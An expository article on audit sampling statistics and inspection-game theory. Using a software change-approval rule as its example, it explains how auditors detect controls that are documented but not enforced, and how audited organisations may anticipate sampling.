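# How audit sampling affects the detection of controls that exist only on paper

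## Documented controls, enforced controls and how auditors sample

A control is a rule or mechanism meant to prevent or catch errors and violations in an organisation. Auditors check controls on behalf of investors, regulators and customers, who cannot look for themselves. A control may operate thousands of times a year, so auditors usually examine a sample of those occasions and generalise to the rest. Whether the sample exposes a control that exists only on paper depends on which occasions the auditor examines and what they accept as evidence for each one.

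Take a rule common in software companies: before a change to the software goes live, a second person must approve it. An engineer writes the change, a colleague reads it and records an approval in the company's ticket system (a database with one entry, or ticket, per change), and only then does the change reach users. Once the company writes this into a policy, it has a documented control. An enforced control is one that staff apply whenever they should and that stops or corrects what it is meant to. The same page of policy is compatible with at least four situations:

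- The approval is enforced. Every change waits until a colleague has read it, and a faulty change goes back to its author.
- The approval is often skipped. Engineers can release a change without it, and close to a deadline they do.
- The approval is unread. A colleague clicks "approve" within seconds, without opening the change.
- The approval is late. Changes go out unapproved, and shortly before the audit a manager works through the list and fills in the missing approvals.

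### Design and operation

Auditors ask whether a control would work if people followed it, and separately whether people do follow it. *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting at companies listed in the United States, makes this distinction explicit. It is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those companies' auditors. In a test of design, the auditor assumes that competent people with the right authority operate the control as prescribed, and assesses whether it would then prevent or detect serious errors or fraud. In a test of operation, the auditor checks whether the control runs as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so.

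A test of design for the approval rule would check who may approve changes, whether authors can approve their own, and whether there is an emergency route around the rule. A sensible policy passes in all four situations because it is the same in each.

Auditors often examine a control's design through a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the final records and question staff along the way. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough ordinarily sufficient for judging design and says that, depending on the risk, it may also be sufficient for judging operation. That second position is lenient where staff skip a control only some of the time, because the one transaction the auditor follows may well be one that somebody approved properly.

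US federal auditors assess implementation as a separate step between design and operating effectiveness, under the *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Implementation means that the control exists and the organisation has put it into use. The manual's full text, which ends with GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026), defines a separate deficiency for each step. The deficiency is one of implementation if the company wrote the approval rule but never introduced it, and one of operation if the company introduced the rule but engineers follow it inconsistently. To judge operation, the auditor considers whether the control ran at the relevant times during the audit period, how consistently it ran, and who or what applied it.

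A good outcome does not show that a control operated. If the software company had no serious faults all year, its reviewers may have caught every bad change, or its engineers may have written few bad changes while nobody reviewed anything. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) reminds auditors that they must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts.

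Under PCAOB rules, a control can count as effective despite some deviations, because no system of controls gives absolute assurance. Auditors therefore have to judge how often a control fails, which is why they sample.

### Four kinds of evidence

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance. The methods also differ in which failures they can detect.

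Inquiry means asking people. A frank engineer can disclose that approvals are skipped, late or unread, and unread approvals leave almost no trace in the records. But a manager who sincerely believes everyone follows the policy will describe an enforced control, and so will an engineer who wants the audit to go smoothly. Inquiry can therefore give an auditor reason to suspect these failures, but it cannot establish that approvals are enforced, and the PCAOB does not accept it as sufficient by itself.

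Observation means watching staff perform the control. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, notes that this evidence covers only the moment of watching and that people may behave differently when watched. A reviewer will read the change if an auditor is sitting nearby. Observation therefore tends to make every version of the approval rule look enforced, and it reveals little about whether staff skip approvals, approve changes unread or approve them late. It is more useful for testing an automatic block. If the auditor asks an engineer to release an unapproved change and sees the system refuse it, that route was blocked at that moment, whatever the engineer's habits. The test doesn't show whether an administrator had switched the block off the month before.

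Inspection, which means examining records, is the natural way to find skipped approvals. The auditor takes a change that went live and looks for its approval. A missing record is strong evidence of a lapse but not proof, because the colleague may have read the change and agreed to it aloud. Late approvals are harder to find, because the auditor has to compare the approval and release times, and this works only if the manager could not alter them. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but it requires extra work when something suggests that a document is not genuine. An approval form with a typed-in date may give no such sign.

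Ordinary inspection cannot detect unread approvals, because the record of an unread approval can look identical to that of a careful one, with the same name, the same button and the same time before release. In its 2013 alert, the PCAOB staff wrote that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. An auditor can search more detailed records than the sign-off for indirect signs, such as a colleague's approval of a long and complicated change eight seconds after it arrived.

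In reperformance, the auditor independently carries out the control again and compares the results. The PCAOB staff gave the example of a company where each branch's financial controller compares monthly expenses with the forecast and the previous year, and investigates large differences. The auditor obtains the same figures, repeats the comparison, and checks whether the controller identified the same differences and dealt with them properly. For the software company, a technically competent auditor would read a sample of approved changes, list the faults a reviewer should have raised, and compare that list with what the reviewer wrote.

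Reperformance is the only one of the four procedures that directly tests whether the reviewer read the change before approving it. But a careful reviewer and one who reads nothing both approve a sound change, so reperformance can distinguish them only when the change contained something to object to. It also doesn't show when the approval took place, so an auditor who wants to catch both late approvals and approvals given without reading the change has to inspect the times and repeat the review.

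According to the PCAOB, more of the same type of evidence cannot compensate for its poor quality. For example, an auditor looking for approvals that were signed without being read learns hardly more from checking 1,000 sign-offs than from checking 25.

### Populations, samples and incomplete lists

Audit standards use much the same sampling terms. *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), sets them out. The population is the full set of items about which the auditor wants to draw a conclusion, here every change that went live during the year. A sampling unit is a single item the auditor can select, here one change. A deviation is a case where the control was required but was not performed as prescribed.

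What counts as a deviation depends on how the auditor words the test. Late approvals pass if the test is "the ticket shows an approval", but fail if it is "someone other than the author approved the change before release". Many companies let engineers fix an emergency first and get approval the next day, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how to treat those cases. For statistical samples, GAO requires a written plan that states what counts as a deviation, the population with its sampling unit and time frame, the selection method and the sample size. Under the FRC's rules, a selected item counts as a deviation if the auditor cannot test it, for instance because the company has lost the paperwork, and no suitable alternative test exists.

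Two things can then go wrong. The first is sampling risk, the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than the same test of every item would. If engineers skipped approval on 50 of 1,000 changes and the auditor draws 25, all 25 may have approvals. An unlucky sample can also make a decent control look bad. The FRC notes that auditors worry mainly about overrating a control, since that is more likely to lead to a wrong opinion, while underrating one usually just causes extra work.

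Nonsampling risk is the risk of missing a problem for reasons other than the choice of sample, such as using a procedure that cannot reveal the problem or failing to recognise a deviation. A larger sample reduces sampling risk but not nonsampling risk. Occasional skipping is largely a sampling problem, because an auditor who selects a skipped approval can see that it is missing. Approvals signed without reading the document are a nonsampling problem for anyone who relies on sign-offs.

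An incomplete list is also a nonsampling problem, and it is easy to overlook. Suppose the auditor asks the software company for a list of the year's changes, and the company exports it from the ticket system. Engineers who bypass approval often skip the ticket as well and make the fix directly on the server, so those changes are not on the list. The auditor draws a random sample from the list, finds an approval for every item, and wrongly concludes that the control works.

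The conclusion applies only to the changes on the list. A sample supports a statement about unexamined items because each of them could have been selected. A change missing from the list had no chance of selection, so the auditor would have obtained the same clean result whether engineers had approved all of the missing changes or none of them, even if the auditor had tested every item on the list. The missing changes were probably approved less often than the listed ones, because the shortcut that bypasses approval also leaves no record of the change.

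The remedy is to sample from a source that does not depend on the control. If the company's servers keep their own log of everything that goes live, the auditor can draw changes from that log and trace each one back to an approval. Financial auditors do the same when they look for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents, an example given in *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling.

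The FRC requires evidence that the population is complete, and the PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces, or the controls over it. But the PCAOB alert describes audit firms that did not fully comply because they tested a control but not the logic of the queries that extracted the data behind it. If a query leaves out a category of changes, by accident or on purpose, the audit will not cover that category.

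### Granularity, frequency and selection

Three choices in the design of an audit recur throughout the evidence on this subject.

Granularity is the size of the unit an auditor examines, together with any size below which items are not examined. An auditor of the software company could select single changes, days, teams or offices. If the auditor asks whether a team reviewed changes in March, the team can truthfully answer yes after reviewing one change out of forty. A size threshold can hide missing reviews in a similar way. If the auditor looks only at changes of more than a hundred lines, engineers can skip approval on every smaller one without producing a deviation in the audit, even though a one-line change can bring down a service.

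Thresholds of this kind are common in financial audits. In *Audit sampling* (2023), a review of seven large audit firms, the FRC found that some audit teams selected every item above a fixed amount with little or no explanation of why that amount was meaningful. Coarse units cause a different problem when an organisation has several sites. PCAOB inspectors found auditors who tested some locations and extended the results to the rest without checking that they ran the same controls.

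Frequency covers how often audits take place and what period each one examines. The PCAOB treats tests as stronger evidence when they cover a longer period or take place closer to the date of the opinion. These two aims conflict when time is short. Auditors often test in the middle of the year and then update the result. The PCAOB alert describes a team that tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end and afterwards asked only a general question about whether anything had changed. If the software company's engineers began skipping approvals in the autumn rush, that question would probably not have uncovered it.

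Under PCAOB standards, an auditor's opinion on internal control applies to a single date, not the whole year. A company that ignored its approval rule until September and then introduced a working replacement can receive a clean opinion in December, provided the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it. The auditor does not have to test the old control to give that opinion.

The selection method is how the auditor chooses which items to test. The PCAOB lists three methods: examining every item, picking specific items for a reason, or taking a sample. Picking specific items makes sense when some are clearly riskier, such as changes released at three in the morning, but the auditor cannot project the results onto the rest.

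The main contrast in sampling is between random selection, which uses a chance mechanism to give each item a known probability of being chosen, and haphazard selection, in which a person picks items while trying to avoid bias. Someone scrolling through a list of tickets may favour recent ones or ones with tidy descriptions, and tidy tickets are perhaps the most likely to have a proper approval. The FRC considers the risk of bias greater with haphazard selection and wants firms to encourage random selection wherever feasible. In several audits, it found that the selection was documented as random when the team had chosen items haphazardly.

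The organisation may also learn to predict the sample. If the auditor tests March every year, the engineers soon know that March's approvals have to be in order. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year, partly to make the tests unpredictable.

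## The probability that a sample catches an unenforced control

Suppose the software company's engineers skip the required approval on a fraction p of all changes, and the auditor picks changes at random from a complete list. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of landing on an approved change. If the company makes thousands of changes a year, taking a few off the list hardly alters the mix, so the auditor can treat the picks as independent. The chance that all n picks land on approved changes is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance of finding at least one deviation is what remains:

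1 − (1 − p)^n

If a control fails on a proportion p of occasions, the auditor needs log(1 − d) ÷ log(1 − p) items, rounded up, for a chance d of detecting a failure. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service uses this calculation to plan its sampling for violations and tabulates the results in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). The auditor needs 22 items for a 90% chance of catching a control that fails on 10% of occasions, and 59 items for a 95% chance of catching one that fails on 5%. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), Christensen, Elder and Glover calculated samples of 22 to 59 items from the policies of large audit firms.

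The same samples do much worse against rarer lapses:

| Share of changes without approval | 22 items | 59 items | 598 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 68% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 20% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

If engineers skip approval on 0.5% of the 10,000 changes they make in a year, 50 unapproved changes go live, and about three in four audits that sample 59 changes would miss all of them. This is consistent with the sample's design. Before choosing a sample size, the auditor has to set a tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which they would still rely on the control, and an auditor who draws 59 items has usually set it at 5%.

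A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. At a 5% risk of error, the tables in *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), put the upper limit on the true error rate at 4.9% after 60 clean items and 11.3% after 25. If engineers skipped approval on 11.3% of changes, a sample of 25 would still come out clean one time in twenty. The textbook margin of error does not work here because a sample without errors gives an estimated standard deviation of zero, which would imply perfect certainty, as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain for errors in money amounts.

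### Small populations

Some controls operate only a few times a year, and then each pick noticeably changes what is left. If there are N occasions and D deviations, the first pick misses with probability (N − D)/N, the second with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for n picks. Multiplying these and subtracting from one gives the exact (hypergeometric) chance of detection:

1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

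Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a manager skipped a monthly check in three months of the year, an auditor who tests four months has a 75% chance of finding a skipped one, while the formula for large populations gives 68%. An auditor who tests ten months is certain to find one, because the manager performed the check in only nine.

Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, works through a larger example from elections. A candidate wins a county of 400 precincts by 1% of the vote, and officials want to know whether someone could have stolen the result. Rivest assumes that a cheat would not dare alter more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Switching a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so each corrupted precinct shifts the margin by up to 40% of its votes. The cheat therefore needs to corrupt at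 least 2.5% of precincts, or ten. Officials must recount 103 precincts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten.

Rivest's rule of thumb for 95% detection, the Rule of Three, is to take a sample large enough to contain three bad items on average. For the county that means 120 precincts, which is somewhat more than necessary because the rule doesn't account for the small population. The rule gives 60 items for a 5% deviation rate and 300 for a 1% rate.

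The rule does not depend on the size of the population. Rivest compares this to well-mixed sand containing a few black grains, where a handful is as likely to include a black one whether it comes from a cup or a beach. The AICPA shows the same effect for a test with a 5% tolerable rate and 1% expected deviations, which needs 45 items from a population of 50, 90 from 1,000, and 93 from either 5,000 or 100,000. Rules such as "test 1% of transactions" therefore have no general statistical basis. By the Rule of Three, a 1% sample is enough only if the population contains at least 300 deviations.

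### Recognising a deviation

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor recognises every deviation they examine. Rivest states this assumption explicitly and gives the example of checking a voting machine's count against a hand recount of paper ballots. The PCAOB makes a similar assumption in the appendix to its sampling standard, where its model of audit risk treats nonsampling risk as negligible. The assumption is reasonable when a ticket has no approval on it, but poor when a colleague approved the change without opening it.

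Let q be the chance that the auditor recognises a deviation when looking at one. A pick now exposes the problem only if it lands on a deviation (probability p) and the auditor recognises it (probability q), so the chance of detection becomes

1 − (1 − pq)^n

Veterinary epidemiologists use this formula to judge whether a region is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) uses the test's sensitivity, the chance that an infected animal tests positive, in place of q.

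When an auditor fails to recognise some defects, the chance of detecting the problem falls as if the defects were rarer. If 5% of approvals are defective and the auditor recognises half of the defects, a sample of 59 approvals has a 78% chance of revealing the problem instead of 95%, and the auditor would need to sample 119 to get back to 95%. If the auditor recognises one defect in ten, the chance with 59 approvals is 26%, the same as if 0.5% of approvals were defective and the auditor recognised every defect.

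If nobody ever applies a control but every ticket carries a convincing approval, p is 1 and detection depends only on q and n. With q at 5%, a sample of 59 items has a 95% chance of exposing the control. That chance falls to 45% with q at 1% and to 6% with q at 0.1%. For any sample size, the chance of detection approaches zero as q does, and at q = 0 the control passes even if the auditor examines every item.

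In theory, a large enough sample would almost certainly expose the control for any fixed q above zero. But the company has only so many occasions to test. If there are 1,000 and q is 0.1%, testing all of them has a 63% chance of exposing the control. The formula also assumes that tests are independent, while an auditor who misses one well-made false approval will probably miss the next for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the auditor's procedure can reveal every false approval and a 95% chance that it can reveal none. The average q is then 5%, but the chance of detection stays at 5% whether the auditor tests one item or a thousand.

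Better evidence can therefore raise the chance of detection far more than a larger sample. Suppose reviewers approve 10% of changes without reading them. An auditor who checks 1,000 sign-offs, with a 0.1% chance (q) of recognising each unread approval, has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who examines only 25 changes, but closely enough to raise q to 50%, has a 72% chance.

Reperformance can expose an unread approval only if the change was faulty, which limits q, the probability that testing one item exposes the failure. If one change in five has a fault that a careful reader would have raised, q is at most 20%, and a sample of 25 items has at most a 99.6% chance of exposing a review that never takes place. If only one change in fifty has such a fault, that chance is at most 40%.

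A low q also limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. Meletis and colleagues distinguish the chance of detecting an infection that is present in a herd from the chance that the herd is free of it after every test comes back negative. The second chance also depends on how likely infection was before testing. Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that nobody applies the approval rule, and that an enforced rule always passes. If the sample had a 95% chance of exposing an unapplied rule, a clean result should lower the suspicion to about 1%. If the sample was 59 sign-offs and q is 0.1%, a clean result should lower it only to 19%.

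### Lapses that come in clusters

Controls often fail for a continuous period, such as when someone disables an automatic block for an upgrade and forgets to re-enable it, or when the usual approver goes on leave. Suppose the approval rule is off for 14 days of a year, every change on those days goes out unapproved, and the number of changes is about the same each day.

If the auditor draws 25 changes at random from the whole year, each has a 14 in 365 chance of falling in the gap, and the sample catches the gap about 62% of the time. If the auditor instead picks five random days and tests five changes from each, the sample is the same size but catches the gap only about 18% of the time. The five changes from a given day are either all approved or all unapproved, so testing more than one adds no information. Both samples contain about one deviation on average, but the five-day sample usually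 contains none and otherwise contains five or more.

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard measure of this loss, the design effect:

1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of items taken from each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the items within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than items from different clusters) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would provide the same information when estimating a rate. With five changes a day and ρ = 1, the design effect is 5, so 25 items provide as much information as five independent ones. Even moderate similarity can greatly reduce the information in a sample. Stevenson describes an aid project that wants to know how many households still use its donated cook stoves. With 75 households in each village and ρ = 0.2,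 the design effect is 15.8, so visiting an entire village provides about as much information as visiting five households chosen at random across the province.

Testing every change from a single period is worse. If the 14 days run consecutively and could have begun at any time of year, an auditor who examines every change made in March has about a one in eight chance of seeing the gap, however many changes there were that month. The AICPA warns against such block samples. In its example, an auditor tests all the payment vouchers from three dates in the year, which counts as only three sampling units out of 250 business days, regardless of the number of vouchers.

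Teams and offices form clusters too. If one team out of twenty ignores the approval rule and all teams make the same number of changes, a random sample of 25 changes from the whole company has a 72% chance of catching that team. Sampling five changes from each of five randomly chosen teams lowers the chance to 25%. Auditors may still choose the second method because visiting five offices costs less than visiting twenty, but they should then judge how much the sample can reveal by the number of offices, not documents.

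A regular pattern can also mislead an auditor who selects at fixed intervals. The AICPA describes a payroll list in which each crew leader is followed by nine workers. Selecting every tenth name yields either all of the crew leaders or none. Similarly, if engineers skip approval on Fridays, an auditor who examines every seventh day has a one in seven chance of examining only Fridays and a six in seven chance of examining none.

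### Stratification

An auditor who suspects where a control is weak can divide the population into groups, or strata, and draw a separate sample from each. Suppose 300 of the software company's 10,000 changes are emergency fixes, and engineers skip approval on 20% of those and none of the others. Then 0.6% of all changes lack approval, and a simple random sample of 59 has about a 30% chance of including at least one of them. If the auditor takes 20 of the 59 from the emergency fixes, the chance rises to about 99%.

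The gain comes from oversampling the suspect group. An auditor who kept each group's share of the population would take about two emergency fixes and catch the problem only 36% of the time. However, oversampling leaves only 39 items for ordinary changes. If engineers were also skipping approval on 5% of those, the auditor would have an 86% chance of finding a skipped approval among them, compared with 95% from a full 59 items. Emergency fixes are also heavily overrepresented in the combined sample, so the auditor cannot read the company's overall deviation rate directly from it. For monetary errors, the PCAOB's sampling standard deals with this by projecting each group's result separately and adding them up. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) says that auditors should generally consult a sampling specialist for designs that involve complex statistics.

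Stratification helps auditors detect a control that fails in recognisable circumstances, such as during emergency fixes, at a newly acquired subsidiary, or in the weeks before a deadline. It does little to detect lapses unrelated to the strata. It also fails when the strata are based on the company's own labels and those labels are wrong. For example, if an engineer records an emergency fix as a routine change, the fix falls into the stratum that the auditor samples least.

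### Discovery sampling

In discovery sampling, the auditor expects no deviations and chooses a sample large enough that it would likely contain at least one if the true rate reached some critical level. The method uses the formula at the start of this section. The AICPA treats it as ordinary control testing with an expected deviation rate of zero. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, which applies the same model to contaminated land, presents it as another way to interpret "accept on zero" inspection, where one bad item is enough to reject a batch.

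The method suits violations so serious that a single example would change the audit, such as a forged approval. For these, the auditor would set the critical rate well below 5%. At a rate of 0.5%, the auditor needs a sample of 598 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. With a sample of that size, the auditor can find visible lapses that are uncommon but recur, without having to guess which strata contain them.

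A random sample rarely catches a violation that happens only once. If a manager overrode the approval rule for one disastrous change out of 10,000, a random sample of 598 includes that change 6% of the time. More generally, Rivest notes that detecting any fraud at all requires, in the worst case, testing every item. A larger sample also doesn't help with forged approvals that look genuine. If 0.5% of approvals are forged and the auditor recognises one forgery in twenty, a sample of 598 reveals a forgery only about 14% of the time.

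### Monetary unit sampling

When auditors test payments, invoices or loans, they often care more about the share of money that lacked approval than the share of transactions. Monetary unit sampling treats each dollar as a sampling unit. In an AICPA example, the auditor adds up the payments in order, picks a random starting point such as the 2,000th dollar, and then takes every 5,000th dollar after it (the 7,000th, the 12,000th and so on). The auditor examines the whole of each payment that contains a selected dollar. A payment of $2,500 has a 50% chance of selection, and any payment of $5,000 or more is certain to be selected.

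Auditors mostly use the method to test account balances, but the AICPA notes that it works for controls as well, with the result expressed as the amount of money that passed through without the control. How much it helps depends on which payments escape approval. Take a company with 100 payments of $95,000 and 5,000 payments of $100, for a total of $10 million, and compare 50 payments picked at random with 50 dollars picked at random:

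| Payments without approval | Share of payments | Share of money | 50 random payments detect it | 50 random dollars detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 large ones | 0.1% | 4.75% | 5% | 91% |
| 500 small ones | 9.8% | 0.5% | 99% | 22% |

Selection by value is good at finding managers who approve large payments without checking them, but it is likely to miss a petty-cash rule that nobody follows. It is also better than a fixed cut-off at catching staff who split payments to stay under a known threshold, because splitting a payment doesn't change the total number of dollars.

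Monetary unit sampling selects items in proportion to their recorded value. Transactions that are unrecorded or recorded at zero therefore have no chance of selection, and understated ones have too small a chance. The auditor has to test negative balances separately. Many controls also involve items with no recorded monetary value, such as access rights, safety checks and one-line software changes, even though a failure in one of these can do enormous damage.

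### False alarms

A strict test also fails sound controls. Suppose the software company enforces its approval rule, but 1% of changes go live without approval by mistake, well within a tolerable rate of 5%. If the auditor accepts only a sample with no deviations, the control fails the test 20% of the time with 22 items and 45% of the time with 59. The risk grows with sample size, so with 598 items even a control with a deviation rate of 0.1% fails 45% of the time.

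One false alarm usually means only extra work for the auditor, but frequent ones give auditors a reason to overlook single deviations, which makes real failures easier to miss. An auditor who draws 60 items and accepts the control only if none shows a deviation will miss a 5% deviation rate about 5% of the time. If the auditor decides afterward to overlook one deviation as a slip, the risk rises to 19%.

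The sound way to allow for honest slips is to plan a larger sample. The AICPA's tables give 93 items with one permitted deviation, or 124 items with two. Both keep the risk of missing a 5% deviation rate at about 5%. For the company with 1% honest slips, the chance of a false alarm falls from 45% to 24% with 93 items and to 13% with 124.

An auditor can avoid testing the larger sample every time by working in steps. In one AICPA plan, the auditor tests 50 items and accepts the control if there are no deviations. Otherwise, the auditor adds up to three more groups of 51, and accepts the control with one deviation among 101 items, two among 152 or three among 203. If a fourth deviation appears at any stage, the auditor stops testing and relies less on the control. Under this plan, an auditor would accept a control with a 5% deviation rate about 10% of the time, the same as with a single sample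 of 45 and no deviations allowed. But the company with 1% honest slips would fail about 8% of the time under the stepwise plan, after 84 items on average, compared with 36% for the single sample.

Auditors cannot tell from the number of deviations alone whether each was an honest slip or a sign that nobody applies the rule, so the AICPA also asks them to consider the cause of each deviation, including whether it was careless or deliberate. Veterinary investigators go further, following up each positive result until they confirm it or show it to be false, as Meletis and colleagues describe. An auditor who asks the company about a missing approval is doing much the same, and may learn that the approval exists in another system. But the company also learns which approval is missing and could create it afterward. Unless the auditor can establish when the record was created, a follow-up meant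 to reduce false alarms can lead the auditor to pass a deviation they had already found.

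## Models of an organisation that anticipates the audit

The formulas in the previous section assume that the deviation rate does not depend on the audit plan. An organisation that knows the plan can lower the rate where the auditor will look. If the software company's engineers skip approval on 10% of the year's changes but know that the auditor always tests March, they can get every March change approved and skip more approvals in the other months. The yearly rate is still 10%, but the chance of detection is zero, compared with 90% if the auditor picked 22 changes at random from the whole year.

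An organisation that breaks a rule may plan how to get past the inspector, unlike a machine that turns out faulty parts, and *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) uses this difference to distinguish inspection from quality control. Game theorists took up the problem in the early 1960s, for arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considered inspectors who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line, and warned that the inspected side might tamper with the population to make detection less likely. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveyed later models, including some for accounting, and described inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party can manipulate.

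### A simple inspection game

The smallest such model has one change and two decisions. The company either reviews the change or skips the review, and the auditor either checks that change afterwards or doesn't. Each side decides without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs here are only illustrative:

| | Company reviews | Company skips |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | auditor −1, company −1 | auditor −1, company −10 |
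| Auditor does not check | auditor 0, company −1 | auditor −20, company 0 |

A review costs the company 1 in staff time, and a skipped review costs it 10 if the auditor finds it. A check costs the auditor 1, and missing a skipped review costs the auditor 20, for instance in lost clients. For now, a check always reveals a skipped review.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor checked every change, the company would review every change, and the auditor could then save money by not checking. If the auditor never checked, the company would never review, and checking would pay again. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options:

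- If the auditor checks with probability a, skipping costs the company 10a on average, while reviewing always costs 1. These are equal at a = 1/10.
- If the company skips with probability s, not checking costs the auditor 20s on average, while checking always costs 1. These are equal at s = 1/20.

The auditor checks 10% of changes and the company skips the review on 5%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the solution for any payoffs that produce the same cycle of best responses.

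Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty doubles to 20, the auditor checks only 5% of changes, but the company still skips 5% of reviews, because that figure depends only on the auditor's costs. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies a game of this kind to AI models, reports that later researchers have debated whether the paradox holds in repeated games or with more than two players. In the simple version, reducing the cost of a check from 1 to 0.5 does reduce skipping, to 2.5% of reviews.

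The company's incentives change a lot if the auditor can examine a change without recognising that its review was skipped. If the auditor recognises half of skipped reviews, a check lowers the company's payoff from skipping by only 5 on average, so the auditor has to check 20% of changes to deter skipping. If the auditor recognises fewer than one in ten, the company does better by skipping even when the auditor checks every change. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that, in general, an organisation complies if its chance of escaping detection is below b ÷ (b + d), where d is what it gains from an undetected violation and b is what it loses from a detected one. Compared with reviewing, the software company gains 1 if a skipped review goes undetected and loses 9 if it is detected, so the threshold is 90%. An auditor who examines only sign-offs is therefore unlikely to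 deter reviewers from approving changes unread.

Avenhaus also applied the game to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. With a fare f, a fine b and a cost e per check, inspectors should check a fraction f/b of passengers, and a fraction e/b will travel without a ticket. At a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, for example, inspectors would check 5% of passengers. The model also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of checking. Munich's figures roughly fitted the formula for how often to check, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. According to Avenhaus, one likely reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were not really random for the people they were meant to catch. Another is that inspectors did not allow enough for differences in how often, when and how long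 people travel. He adds that when inspectors divide a population into strata, they should check most in the strata where violators gain most, and that violations will also concentrate there.

### Announcing the probability but not the dates

An auditor who publishes the dates of the checks tells the company when it can safely skip reviews, but announcing the sampling rate can deter skipping. In the game above, suppose the auditor announces that it will randomly select slightly more than 10% of changes, and the company believes it. The expected loss from skipping a review is then slightly more than 1 for each change, so the company reviews them all.

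The auditor checks about as often with the announcement as without it, but its average loss, counting both checks and missed violations, falls from 1 per change to about 0.1. The company now skips nothing, so the auditor's only remaining loss comes from the checks. The company's loss is 1 per change either way. Avenhaus and colleagues call this inspector leadership. As von Stengel notes, only the inspector can lead, because an organisation with a legal duty can't announce that it will break the rules.

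The announcement works only if the company believes it. Once the company reviews everything, each check costs the auditor 1 and finds nothing, so the auditor is tempted to stop. If the company suspects this, it has no reason to keep reviewing. Von Stengel's solution is to let a roulette wheel or similar device decide, with a verifiable probability, whether an inspection takes place. A contract or law that fixes the share of changes to check could do the same. It would also protect the audit from a manager who cuts the budget after three years of clean results, which the checks themselves may have caused.

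Announcements can also help when a sound control sometimes fails the test. Avenhaus shows that if false alarms are possible and both sides choose at the same time, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. But an inspector who credibly announces how strict the test will be can choose a level of strictness at which the organisation complies.

### Visits that the organisation can count

Many audits take place on site, where the company can see them and so knows how many visits are still to come. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes Dresher's model of this situation as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can inspect on only some of the available days, and the smuggler knows how many inspections there will be and sees each one as it happens.

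Suppose the auditor makes one visit in a 12-month year, and the company loses as much from being caught as it gains from an undetected violation. By von Stengel's formula, the auditor should visit in each month from January to November with probability 1/13, and in December with probability 2/13. December gets extra weight because a company that has already had its visit can commit violations undetected for the rest of the year.

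The auditor can again gain by announcing these probabilities. The company then complies while a visit is still possible, but starts violating the rule after the last one. An auditor who waits until the year ends and then samples from all 12 months avoids this problem, because every change could still be selected until the draw. This works only if the company can't alter the records before the sample is drawn.

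The best time to inspect depends heavily on what happens after a detection. With 20 periods and one inspection, von Stengel's inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/21. Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a version with the same payoffs in which the violator can continue after being caught, and their inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/2. An auditor borrowing a schedule from these models would therefore need to know whether one finding leads to much closer supervision of the company or only to a penalty.

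Even in theory, surprise inspections aren't always best. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who inspects a firm that cares about its reputation for quality. If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm to make an effort, random inspections are best, with the same chance of one at every moment. If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality, reviews at fixed intervals are better. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that fixed intervals achieve the most compliance in a model where firms are also supposed to report their own lapses. But in that model compliance begins and ends at random moments, at a rate that depends on the firm's effort, so the firm cannot fix everything just before a visit. Fixed dates are much riskier for a rule like second-person approval, which engineers can start following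 the morning the auditor arrives. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment in which fish vendors, who could adapt about as quickly, hid sales more often when inspectors kept to a predictable schedule.

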